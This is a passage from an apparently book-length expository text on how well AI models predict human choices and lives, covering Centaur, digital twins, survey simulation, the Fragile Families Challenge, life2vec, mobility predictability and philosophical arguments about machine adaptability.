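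A machine that reached new ideas before people did would be in Darwin's position. It could predict some of their discoveries, but not its own. If its discoveries also changed how people lived, neither the machine nor anyone else could predict how their shared society would develop in the long term.

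## How well models predict choices in laboratory tasks

Psychologists can prevent a model's predictions from influencing the people it concerns by not showing them the predictions. In a typical laboratory experiment, each participant makes dozens or hundreds of small choices, such as which of two slot machines to play, and the researchers later compare these choices with the model's predictions. Most models cover only one kind of task. For example, a theory of how people value gambles cannot predict how well they will remember a list of digits. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented a single model, Centaur, for any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

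### How Centaur works

Binz and colleagues started with the version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 that has 70 billion *parameters*, or adjustable numbers. They *fine-tuned* it, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of examples. These came from Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The researchers turned each person's session into a text containing the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. Fine-tuning did not change Llama's own parameters. It adjusted a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, and took about five days on one processor.

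Suppose Marta, our commuter, takes part in an experiment where she must learn which shapes belong to group R and which to group C. She sees a small white triangle, presses R, and learns that R was correct. Then she sees a big black square, presses C, and learns that the correct answer was R. Next she sees a big black triangle. Centaur receives a text description of everything up to her next choice and returns a probability for each key, perhaps 70 per cent for R and 30 per cent for C. The researchers then add the key Marta pressed to the text, so each prediction is based on her actual earlier choices.

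### Reading the scores

If a model gave probability p to the choice a person made, its score for that choice is −ln p, the *negative log-likelihood*. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave that choice a probability of 1 would score 0. Suppose Centaur gave 90 per cent to one of Marta's choices and 40 per cent to the next. The scores are 0.105 and 0.916, with an average of 0.51. Calculating e⁻ˢ converts an average score s back into a typical probability, here 60 per cent. This is a little below the ordinary average of 65 per cent because confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A choice given only 1 per cent adds 4.6 to the total.

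Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, reran Centaur on 38 tasks from Psych-101. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.524, which means it typically gave a probability of about 59 per cent to the choice the person made.

Whether 59 per cent is good depends on the number of options. In one task, people choose between two options at each step, and Centaur scored 0.53, or 59 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Another task has eight options, and Centaur scored 0.64, which is only 53 per cent, but guessing would give 12.5. To compare such tasks, Oh and Gobet calculate how much of the distance from guessing to perfect prediction a model covers. On the 34 tasks where they could calculate this, Centaur averaged 46 per cent and the psychologists' specialised models 30 per cent.

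### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Averaged over all the choices in the test, Centaur scored 0.44 (64 per cent), Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.58 (56 per cent), and a group of specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (57 per cent). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Its score of 0.44 is lower than Oh and Gobet's 0.524 partly because Binz and colleagues weighted every choice equally, which gives large experiments more influence, whereas Oh and Gobet weighted every task equally.

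The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur, because Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants. If a participant is unusually cautious, a gambling model fitted to the average person will keep overestimating how often she gambles, whereas Centaur can use her earlier choices to adjust its predictions. The result is still impressive, because one model did better than 14 that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task.

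They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data:

- In one familiar game, people choose a spaceship that takes them to a planet, where they look for treasure. Another research team had replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 on this version, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a specialised model.
- Psych-101 includes games with two slot machines, and some with more than three, but none with exactly three. On a three-option game, Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and a specialised model 0.98, which is only slightly better than guessing.
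- The researchers had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. On questions from a law school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, so the typical probability rose from about 15 to 19 per cent.

Some of these tasks are newer than others. The magic carpet game is the spaceship game in different words, and adding a third slot machine is a modest change. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that nobody can judge Centaur's performance without looking carefully at what was in its training data.

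In a harder test, Binz and colleagues let Centaur play whole games by itself, with its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. In a slot machine game, it earned 54.1 points on average, and people earned 52.8. In the spaceship game, some people repeat whatever brought a reward, others work out which spaceship leads where, and many do a bit of both. Centaur's simulated players showed the same mixture. This is evidence for what we call a type-level model, at least of people playing these games.

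### Small models and a possible ceiling

Oh and Gobet asked whether a model needs 70 billion parameters to predict people this well. They fine-tuned fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Their main comparison covers eight of these, from the Qwen and Llama families, because the models in the other families differ in age and in how much text they can process, as well as in size. They tested the models on participants in the Psych-101 experiments whose data was not used in training, and on eighteen experiments that were not used in training at all.

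| | Familiar experiments, new people | Unfamiliar experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight fine-tuned models | 0.509 (60%) | 0.788 (45%) |
| Worst of the eight | 0.537 (58%) | 1.033 (36%) |
| Best model without fine-tuning | 0.647 (52%) | 0.869 (42%) |

The two columns come from different tasks, so only the differences within each column mean much. On familiar experiments, the eight models are only 0.028 apart, and Centaur's 0.524 falls in the middle of them. Fine-tuning improved these scores by 0.188 on average, while moving from the smallest Qwen model to one with 23 times as many parameters improved them by just 0.019. On unfamiliar experiments, the best and worst models are 0.244 apart, almost nine times the gap on familiar ones. For a tenfold increase in size, the fine-tuned Qwen models improved by 0.014 on familiar experiments and 0.104 on unfamiliar ones.

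Oh and Gobet think the models may be close to the noise ceiling on the familiar experiments. Larger models hardly do better than smaller ones, which suggests that size isn't what limits them. When fine-tuning could adjust enough parameters, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters in total matched Centaur. More data didn't help much either. Successive doublings of the number of participants improved their largest model by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. The simplest explanation is that little remains to predict, because people in these experiments choose partly at random.

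But giving people the same choices twice would provide more direct evidence. Oh and Gobet concede that Psych-101 may contain patterns that this kind of training cannot extract, in which case all the models would stop improving at the same point for a different reason. Any ceiling would also apply only to predictions from the text of a session, and more facts about the participants could raise it.

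Performance on the unfamiliar experiments shows no sign of a ceiling, since the largest model in each family was clearly the best. Fine-tuning also helped much less on these experiments. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best ordinary model on familiar experiments, but only three did on unfamiliar ones. More participants of the same kind would probably not change this. More kinds of experiment might, but Oh and Gobet did not test that, because every subset of their data included all 160 experiments.

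### Whether the models use the task or only the run of choices

If a participant has pressed the left key on nine of the last ten trials, a program can predict "left" without using any information about what the keys do. Several critics suspect that Centaur owes much of its success to shortcuts like this. In *Centaur may have learned a shortcut that explains away psychological tasks* (2025), Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed nearly everything from the text except the earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. According to Oh and Gobet's summary of these studies, Centaur kept most of its accuracy. But each study covered only four experiments.

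Oh and Gobet repeated the test on 27 experiments with their eight main models, removing the information in stages. After each stage, they measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained, where 1 means all of it and 0 means the model did no better than guessing.

| What the text still contained | Share of the advantage that survived |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
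| The layout and the choices, with vague words in place of what people saw and what resulted | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and a list of permitted keys | −0.26 |

Masking what people saw and what resulted accounts for 75.7 per cent of the total loss. With this masking, the text might say that Marta saw "a shape" and won "some points", but not which shape or how many points. A negative share means the model did worse than guessing. For example, a model that gave the right one of two keys a probability of 61 per cent with the full text would give it about 49 per cent after masking. Xie and Zhu's result held for the two sequential tasks that both studies included, but it does not hold for most tasks.

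The masking result is strong evidence that the trained models use what people saw and what happened to them, but weaker evidence that good predictions require this information. The models had not been trained on texts full of vague phrases, so some of the decline in performance may come from the odd wording. To find out how well a model can predict from choices alone, researchers would have to train one only on choices.

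In two experiments, Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the earlier trials. In the first, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the sets of objects are unrelated. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions. In the second, people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Shuffling did change these predictions, as it should, because each offer depends on the previous answer. This difference between the experiments would be unexpected if the model had merely learned to continue a sequence.

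Some support comes from research on programming, a subject far from slot machines. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine published studies in which people did tasks such as working out what a piece of code would do or rating how readable it was. Centaur's predictions were closer to people's answers than Llama's. Centaur also depended less than Llama on the earlier answers and gained more from information about the task, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the shortcut theory were right.

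Liu and Ding's point about instructions holds up better. The models lost only 16 per cent of their advantage when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions, probably because the layout of the trials is often enough to identify a familiar experiment. But people follow instructions. If an experimenter kept everything else the same and asked Marta to lose as many points as possible, she would start choosing the worse slot machine at once. A model that makes little use of instructions might keep predicting that she would choose the better one.

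### Why assistants make worse models of people

Developers make chatbots by taking a *base model*, a language model that has learned only to continue texts, and training it further to follow requests and reason correctly. This further training is called *post-training*. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training affects a model's predictions of people. They used Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that contains 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 participants.

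In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than the assistant made from it. Measured as an *effect size* (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), the average loss was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small, as 0.2 counts as small by convention, but they have grown. Among the Qwen models, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people.

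One likely reason is that developers train assistants to give correct answers, while people make characteristic mistakes. The loss was among the largest in reasoning tasks, where such mistakes are common. Assistants' predictions may also be overconfident and leave out the randomness in human choices. But overconfidence alone could leave a model's most likely choice unchanged. Binz and colleagues found that this choice matched people's less often than before, so overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation.

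Further training can make a model better at predicting people. Centaur, which was made by further training a base model, predicted people better than that base model did on tasks outside its training data, with an effect size of 0.28. Whether further training helps depends on what developers train the model to do. Training a model to be a better assistant may therefore make it worse at predicting people, unless its developers aim for both.

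The researchers also added facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, to the text. This hardly changed how well the models predicted that person's choices, with effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02, so adding information about an individual is not enough to turn a good type-level model into a token-level one.

### Prediction without a theory

In an early version of their paper, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, called their model "the first foundation model of human cognition". Many psychologists objected. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur is a model of behaviour and leaves cognition out. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

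1. A theory of cognition has to describe the mechanisms that produce behaviour.
2. Centaur predicts behaviour without describing any such mechanism.
3. So Centaur is not a theory of cognition, and making it more accurate will not turn it into one.

They add that a good theory rules things out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes. But if someone trained a model like Centaur on invented data with these patterns, it would learn them just as readily. Binz and colleagues did show that, in one set of games, the trained Centaur predicted human moves with 64 per cent accuracy and an artificial player's moves with only 35 per cent. This shows that Centaur has learned human patterns, but not that its design would have prevented it from learning others.

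The difference matters when a model is applied to something new. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur could recall lists of up to 256 digits, when most people manage about seven. A theory that human memory has a limited capacity would have predicted that people fail on such long lists, even if nobody had tested them. Centaur has no such limit built in, so its results can be absurd on long lists even if it is accurate on lists like those in its training data.

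Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants did slightly different experiments. Many participants looked at pictures or had to respond quickly, while Centaur was given a written description. Nobody has tested whether people would behave the same way if they were given the written versions.

Oh and Gobet, who trained models of the same kind, agree that these models are not theories, but see them as a way to find out how much a theory has left to explain. Binz and colleagues had given an example, using an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts approved of them. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more approvals and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule predicted choices better than the existing theories but worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked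 at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, and found that people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert liked it. They changed the rule so that people weigh the number of approvals and the experts' reliability together. The new rule predicted choices as well as Centaur did and is easy to understand. A model can therefore help people find an explanation without providing one itself, though in this case the researchers still had to recognise the pattern and write the rule.

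Even so, Centaur is not close to a complete model of a person. On the experiments in Psych-101, models of this kind may already be nearly as accurate as possible given the same information. But a complete model has to work in any situation, and Psych-101 contains only tasks that could be written as text. Most of them are about learning and decision-making, and most of the participants are from rich Western countries. Marta spends very little of her life on such tasks. Because there is no theory of when these models will work, researchers would have to test one in other situations to find out whether it predicts her behaviour there.

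## How well models predict particular people and their lives

A participant's age, education and questionnaire answers hardly helped Binz and colleagues' models predict that person's choices in laboratory tasks. But people may differ little in such tasks, since few have a characteristic way of choosing between slot machines. They differ more in their opinions, friendships and careers, and researchers have tried to capture these differences with *digital twins*, each a model built from one person's data and meant to answer or act as that person would.

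### Twins made from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built digital twins of 1,052 American adults, and in a 2026 revision they used a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. Each participant first talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked about their life story and their views on society and improvised follow-up questions. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and took a personality test. They also played five games for real money, including the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

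To make a twin, the researchers put a person's interview transcript, about 6,500 words long, into the language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. For comparison, they made some twins from demographic facts alone, such as age, gender and race, and others from the interview plus the person's other survey answers. They always kept the answer being predicted out of the prompt, and they dropped 27 survey questions that the interviewer had already more or less asked.

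| | Survey: exact matches | Personality: average error on a scale of 1 to 5 | Games: average error on a scale of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for everyone | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Twin from demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

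Earlier versions of the paper became known for scores that the researchers divided by each person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives these scores for predicting survey answers as 0.83 with the interview, 0.86 with survey answers added to it, and 0.74 with demographic facts alone. The twins scored 0.80 on personality and 0.66 on the games.

Dividing in this way allows for people's inconsistency but, as with the noise ceiling, also gives credit for guesses that require no knowledge of the person. In the table, the best twin scores 72.8/79.5, or 0.92, but giving the most common answer to every question would score 0.75. On the economists' completeness measure, with the person's own consistency as the limit, the best twin scores 0.67, the interview twin 0.50 and the demographic twin 0.05.

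So the interviews did give the model some information about individuals. Park and colleagues found that a transcript contained an explicit answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, one can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of each interview was redundant, since removing 80 per cent of the transcript lowered the score only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

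Neither interviews nor survey answers helped in the games. No twin predicted people's choices clearly better than the average choice did, partly because the twins played more like people who care only about money. People's accounts of themselves may not reveal what they do when generosity costs them money. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that matching recorded answers is a narrow test, since it does not show whether a twin could fool someone who knows the person well. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

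### Telling one person from another

Park and colleagues' survey questions covered much the same topics as the material they gave the twins. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins on less familiar topics. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. They then put the same questions to twins made from the earlier answers with GPT-4.1.

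The researchers measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the full range of the scale. Random answers scored 0.629. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts. The twins, which also had the person's answers to hundreds of other questions, scored 0.748. The extra 0.002 could easily be due to chance.

Peng and colleagues also calculated, for each question, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of answers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was higher for the full twins (0.20) than for the demographic ones (0.15), but 0.20 is still low.

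A twin can improve on one measure without improving on the other. Suppose Marta, our commuter, rates her lack of control over her life at 2 out of 7, and a colleague of the same age and background rates his at 4. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, so each is wrong by one point. Full twins answer 3 for Marta and 5 for her colleague. Each is still wrong by one point, but their answers correctly show that the colleague feels less in control.

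The twins' mistakes followed patterns. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the demographic twins' answers than to those of the people they represented. The twins were less accurate for people with little education, low income or strong political views. Their answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of technology, such as hiring algorithms, than their originals' answers did. They also showed more knowledge and better reasoning. People tend to keep a preselected option, and the twins did so in a well-known version of the experiment but not in a new one, probably because the famous result was in their training text.

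Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested whether twins predict anything beyond the average answer to each question. They reanalysed four published datasets, including Peng and colleagues', and compared each twin with a predictor that used the average of the other participants' answers as its prediction for each person. This predictor was more accurate than the twins in all four datasets, by 1 to 3 points out of 100.

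We can test whether a twin captures how one person differs from others by subtracting the average answer from both the person's answer and the twin's. If the average is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 and Marta answers 80, her deviation is +20. A twin that answers 61 is only 19 points off, but its deviation is +1, so it misses almost all of what sets Marta apart. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins' deviations accounted for 2 to 11 per cent of the variation in people's deviations. The figure for Peng and colleagues' data was 4 per cent, and it fell almost to zero when Ahn and colleagues reassigned the twins to the wrong people, so the twins contained a little information about their originals.

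Some of the rest is noise that nobody could predict. In one of the datasets, participants had answered the same questions twice, and 61 per cent of the variation in their deviations was stable. The twins accounted for 5 per cent. Nearly all of the stable variation was specific to the question, as when somebody who is easy-going about most things can't bear getting wet, and only a small part came from people who answer higher or lower than others on most questions. The twins recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent.

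These results seem to conflict with Park and colleagues', whose best twins beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points. The newer language model may explain some of the difference, but the choice of questions probably matters more. In Ahn and colleagues' data, the twins did far better on ten questions about people's support for policies than on the other 29 questions compared. Park and colleagues' survey also asks mainly about politics, religion, work and family, which people talk about in interviews. Kinzinger and Hartmann made twins from a German household panel, whose members answer hundreds of questions about their circumstances, and tested them on other questions from the same panel. The best correlation with people's answers was 0.59, three times Peng and colleagues' figure. Twins can apparently predict a person's answers fairly well on subjects close to those in the record,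 but not much better than a type-level model could on other subjects.

The same weakness appears when twins have to judge other people. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) made twins of 710 people from recordings of their video calls with strangers. They then had pairs of twins hold a first conversation and compared the outcome with a real call between the same two people. From the simulated conversation, a model could predict to some extent how well a pair would get on, almost as well as it could from the real one. But when asked which of the two had liked the other more, the twins were right in 53 to 54 per cent of pairs, hardly better than chance.

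### Simulated populations

Twins that are often wrong about individuals may still be useful for estimating what a whole population thinks. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel whose members answer surveys year after year, making twins from answers given before 2023 and testing them on later ones. In the larger of their two tests, the model GPT-5.4 matched 48 per cent of individual answers with no information about the person, and 53 per cent with a profile and the most relevant earlier answers. The same information brought the overall distribution of simulated answers 42 per cent closer to the real one. The twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst for people with unusual patterns of answers. They also largely failed to reproduce which people resembled one another.

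Averaging the answers of many digital twins largely cancels errors about individuals, but adding more twins doesn't remove errors they all share. Peng and colleagues calculated that the average answer of all their twins was about as close to the true average as the average of ten real people would be. A researcher who can survey ten members of the public may therefore learn as much about the average from them as from a thousand twins.

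Other researchers predict groups directly, without modelling individuals. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on published survey results from about 40 countries to predict how the answers of a group, such as women over 65, differ from the national figure. When a group really differed, the model got the direction right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simple statistical method. On questions held back from training, about 4.5 per cent of a group's predicted answers would have to change to match the real results. If the national figure were used as the prediction instead, only 5.6 per cent would have to change, because most groups don't differ much from their country. Imam's company sells a product based on the model and has not released the model or its training data.

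His most revealing example is a planned metro closure. Transport planners have a rule of thumb for how many passengers change their habits when a journey takes longer, which here gives 9.3 per cent. Starting from that figure, the model predicts 11.8 per cent. Without it, the model predicts 45 per cent, almost regardless of the length of the delay. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody knows the right figure, but passengers surely care whether they lose two minutes or thirty. Information about how groups answer surveys was not enough for the model to predict how people respond to a change.

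Some kinds of personal data are also of little use for predicting groups. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had a language model write descriptions of people from their film reviews or shopping histories, then used the descriptions to simulate surveys. These rarely worked better than telling the model a single fact about each person, such as their sex. Descriptions based on people's answers to some of a survey's questions did help predict answers to the others.

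### Predicting how children's lives turn out

It may be harder to predict what will happen to people over several years than what they will say on a questionnaire at one moment. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested long-term prediction in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results they published in 2020. They used an American study that had followed thousands of families from the birth of a child around the year 2000. They gave 160 teams of researchers nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family up to the child's ninth birthday, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household was in material hardship or had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

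The organisers scored the predictions by R², the share of variance explained. A model that predicts the average for everybody scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. This is stricter than counting correct answers. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6 per cent of the families had been evicted, so a model that predicted no evictions would have been right for 94 per cent of them.

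The best models scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The score for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was only a tenth smaller than from predicting the average for every child. The organisers also tried a simple model with four facts: the mother's education, race and marital status, and one earlier measure related to the outcome. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better than this model.

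Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, many with children whose grades were much better or worse than predicted. Like the economists who study completeness, they separate *learning error*, which a better model could remove, from *irreducible error*, which no model could remove using the same data. Suppose several children have the same record, so a model has to give them all the same prediction. If half of them get grades of 3.5 and half get 2.5, the best prediction is the average, 3.0, and the irreducible error, measured as mean squared error, is 0.25. A model that predicts 2.8 adds a learning error of 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.29.

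Some of the cases that Lundberg and colleagues describe would have been easier to predict with better records. A girl they call Lola did better than expected at school, although her mother was involved in illegal activities. An elderly neighbour got her ready every morning, and her grandparents gave her a home and an address near a better school, but no survey question had covered such help. Another girl, Hennessey, had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, so the survey could not record that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out.

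In other cases, the decisive event came after the last survey. Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed, and she later dropped out of school. Charles had bad grades in the term the study measured because he was taking online classes in the basement and playing video games there. His mother made him come back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

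### Lives in the Danish registers

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) argues that the Challenge made lives look less predictable than they are because its data were not detailed enough. Denmark keeps registers of the income, jobs, addresses and medical diagnoses of its six million inhabitants, dated to the day. The researchers turned each event into a short sentence in an artificial language, and each life into a sequence of these sentences. They trained their model, life2vec, to fill in hidden events, much as a language model learns to fill in missing words. They then trained it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the four years after 2015.

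The model life2vec scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That was about 11 per cent better than the other methods tested, including the life tables that insurers use. The model also did better than chance at predicting people's answers to four questions about how outgoing they were.

This is real progress, but it hardly overturns the result of the Challenge. Squaring the score, which is a kind of correlation, gives a share of variance of about 0.17. The comparison with 0.19 for school grades is rough, because the outcomes and samples differ, but it doesn't suggest that lives are far more predictable in Denmark. Life2vec also had an easier task in one respect, because its predictions began the day after its data ended, whereas the Challenge had a gap of six years. And it did better for people with more medical events on record, some of whom presumably already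 had the illness that would kill them.

Dutch registers may still lead to better predictions. *The Book of Life approach* (2025), by Mark Verhagen and colleagues, describes how to turn them into ordinary prose about each person, including their family and surroundings, so that large language models can read it. Researchers still have to show that this richer material improves predictions.

### What 93 per cent predictability means

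A much higher figure comes from a 2010 study by Chaoming Song and colleagues, who reported that human movement is potentially 93 per cent predictable. They had three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users, showing which mast had handled each call, and divided the time into hours. The figure is a ceiling they calculated from how regular the movements were, and no program had predicted 93 per cent of anybody's movements.

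They measured regularity by *entropy*, the average uncertainty about the next hour for somebody who knows the person's past movements. One bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. If a person's entropy is S and they visit N places, the highest possible share of correct guesses, Π, is the solution of

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The last is the uncertainty about which other place the person is in if that guess is wrong. If Marta visits 50 places and her entropy is 0.76 bits, Π is 0.93.

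This is less impressive than it sounds, because people stay in one place most of the time. Suppose Marta moves four times a day. A program that guesses every hour that she is where she was an hour earlier will be right 20 times out of 24, or 83 per cent of the time. If it guesses every minute, it will be right 99.7 per cent of the time without predicting any of her moves. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) therefore examines where people go when they do move, and puts the upper limit for predicting that at about 71 per cent.

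The number is uncertain even as a ceiling. According to *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016), it falls to between 81 and 85 per cent if we count only places the person could have reached in time. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) argues that the usual method overestimates entropy for short records, which makes the ceiling too low. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) mentions researchers who lowered the ceiling to 88 per cent and then found that simple models predicted some movements more accurately than that.

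These figures are of little use for predicting what people will do in new situations. The entropy is calculated from past movements, so the ceiling applies to the future only if the person keeps moving in the same way. Three months of Marta's commuting would give her a high ceiling, but would not show where she would go if a flood closed the bridge or a firm abroad offered her a job. One study found a ceiling of 85 per cent for people in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. Their movements were regular even then, but that does not mean anyone could have predicted the new pattern from pre-earthquake records.

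### Missing data, weak models and unsettled events

A model can get a person wrong because its data lacked the necessary information, because it used the data poorly, or because the outcome depended on something that had not been settled yet. Lundberg and colleagues call error from poor use of the data learning error, and error from the other two causes irreducible error. Researchers can estimate how much of the error comes from the data. *As good as it gets?* bases its estimate on the fact that a model must treat nearly identical records nearly alike. If people with such records turn out very differently, no model can predict their outcomes well from those data.

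Better machines could most easily reduce the errors that come from weak models. Ahn and colleagues gave an old statistical method the records used to build one set of twins, and the method also learned from other people's answers to the question. It explained 15 per cent of the variation in how people differed from the average, while the twins explained 5 per cent, so the records contained information that the language model had not used. Park and colleagues raised their twins' score from 72.8 to 75.2 per cent by training a smaller model on other participants' answers.

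In the Challenge, a cleverer algorithm would probably have helped less, because the 160 teams had already tried many different methods. They had only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if each of the nearly 13,000 pieces of information had been a yes or no, there would have been far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. Adding facts about each child reduces the irreducible error but makes learning harder unless there are also more children. A model that already contained a good deal of information about families from other sources might need fewer examples.

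Machines can also help to fill gaps in the data. An AI interviewer can talk to a thousand people for two hours each, which would take a large team of human interviewers, but somebody has to know what to ask. Lundberg and colleagues found that the missing information differed from family to family, and they did not find a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The missing information included a neighbour in one family, the lack of a harsher answer option in another, and a basement gym that one boy's landlord had built for him. A machine would have to observe nearly everything in a child's life to catch all such details, and many families would refuse.

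We can't always tell whether an event was already settled when a forecast was made. If Bella's father died of a slow illness, a doctor might have found signs of it when she was nine, so the problem was missing data. If he died in a road accident, even a complete record of the family at that time would have contained no sign of it. Having a computer track every driver in the city as well would not have helped much over six years, because small disturbances grow too quickly in a chaotic system. For events like these, even a complete model of Bella could only give the odds. A machine that kept collecting data could lower its forecast of her grades soon after the death, but that would be a new prediction over a shorter period, using knowledge nobody had when she was nine.

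## What adaptability is, and how people and machines compare

When a flood closes the bridge, Marta's past commutes no longer predict what she will do, but she adapts with little trouble. She reads the notice, calls the office, and finds another way across or stays home. People who doubt that machines can match us often appeal to this kind of flexibility, and the argument is almost four hundred years old.

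### Reason as a universal instrument

René Descartes argued in 1637 that machines could not match people's ability to adapt. He could imagine a machine that spoke words and cried out when touched in a certain spot, and he allowed that it might do some things better than people do. But he thought people would eventually be able to tell it was a machine, because it could not answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. He argued that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, and that nobody could fit in enough parts for everything that happens in a life. People have reason instead, which he called a "universal instrument which can be used in all kinds of situations".

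Turing considered a similar objection in 1950, that no machine could behave in as many different ways as a person. He replied that this was just another way of saying that machines could not store much. Until shortly before then, few machines could store even a thousand digits.

A program can store methods instead of a response for every situation. A table of all those responses would not fit into the universe, so more storage would not help. But the instructions for long multiplication fit on one page, and they work for numbers nobody has ever multiplied before.

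In *Plastic Machines*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler argues that general methods face a different difficulty, the *frame problem*. A machine that knows a great deal has to find the few things that matter now. When the bridge closes, what matters to Marta is the ferry timetable, not the price of butter. Rules of thumb about relevance would only start the endless regress of rules that Dreyfus described.

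Wheeler thinks special-purpose mechanisms avoid this problem as long as the kind of activity stays the same. He describes a simulated robot, built by Anil Seth, that moves among power sources and traps. Separate links run from its sensors to its wheels, which combine the signals. The robot puts its most urgent needs first, although no part of it compares the options. Such links do not explain how a machine could keep switching between kinds of activity at the right moments in a changing world. Wheeler calls a machine that could do this a *plastic machine*. He does not claim that building one is impossible, and he thinks that if people are machines, they are plastic ones.

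Language models seem to be at least a partial answer. To choose its next word, a model weights each earlier piece of the text by its relevance to that word. Training has already fixed the numbers that determine these weights, so the model doesn't need a rule for choosing which rule to use, and the regress never starts. A model can go from tax law to a birthday poem and back without being told that the subject has changed. It can also pass for a person in five minutes of typed conversation, as the Turing test results showed. Wheeler had a much longer test in mind, which was to stay relevant through all the changing situations of an ordinary life.

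### How new a situation is

Landgrebe and Smith adopt Stern's definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to new situations, but this definition leaves open what counts as new. The flood is new to Marta, but she has come across closed roads before and has been phoning the office for years.

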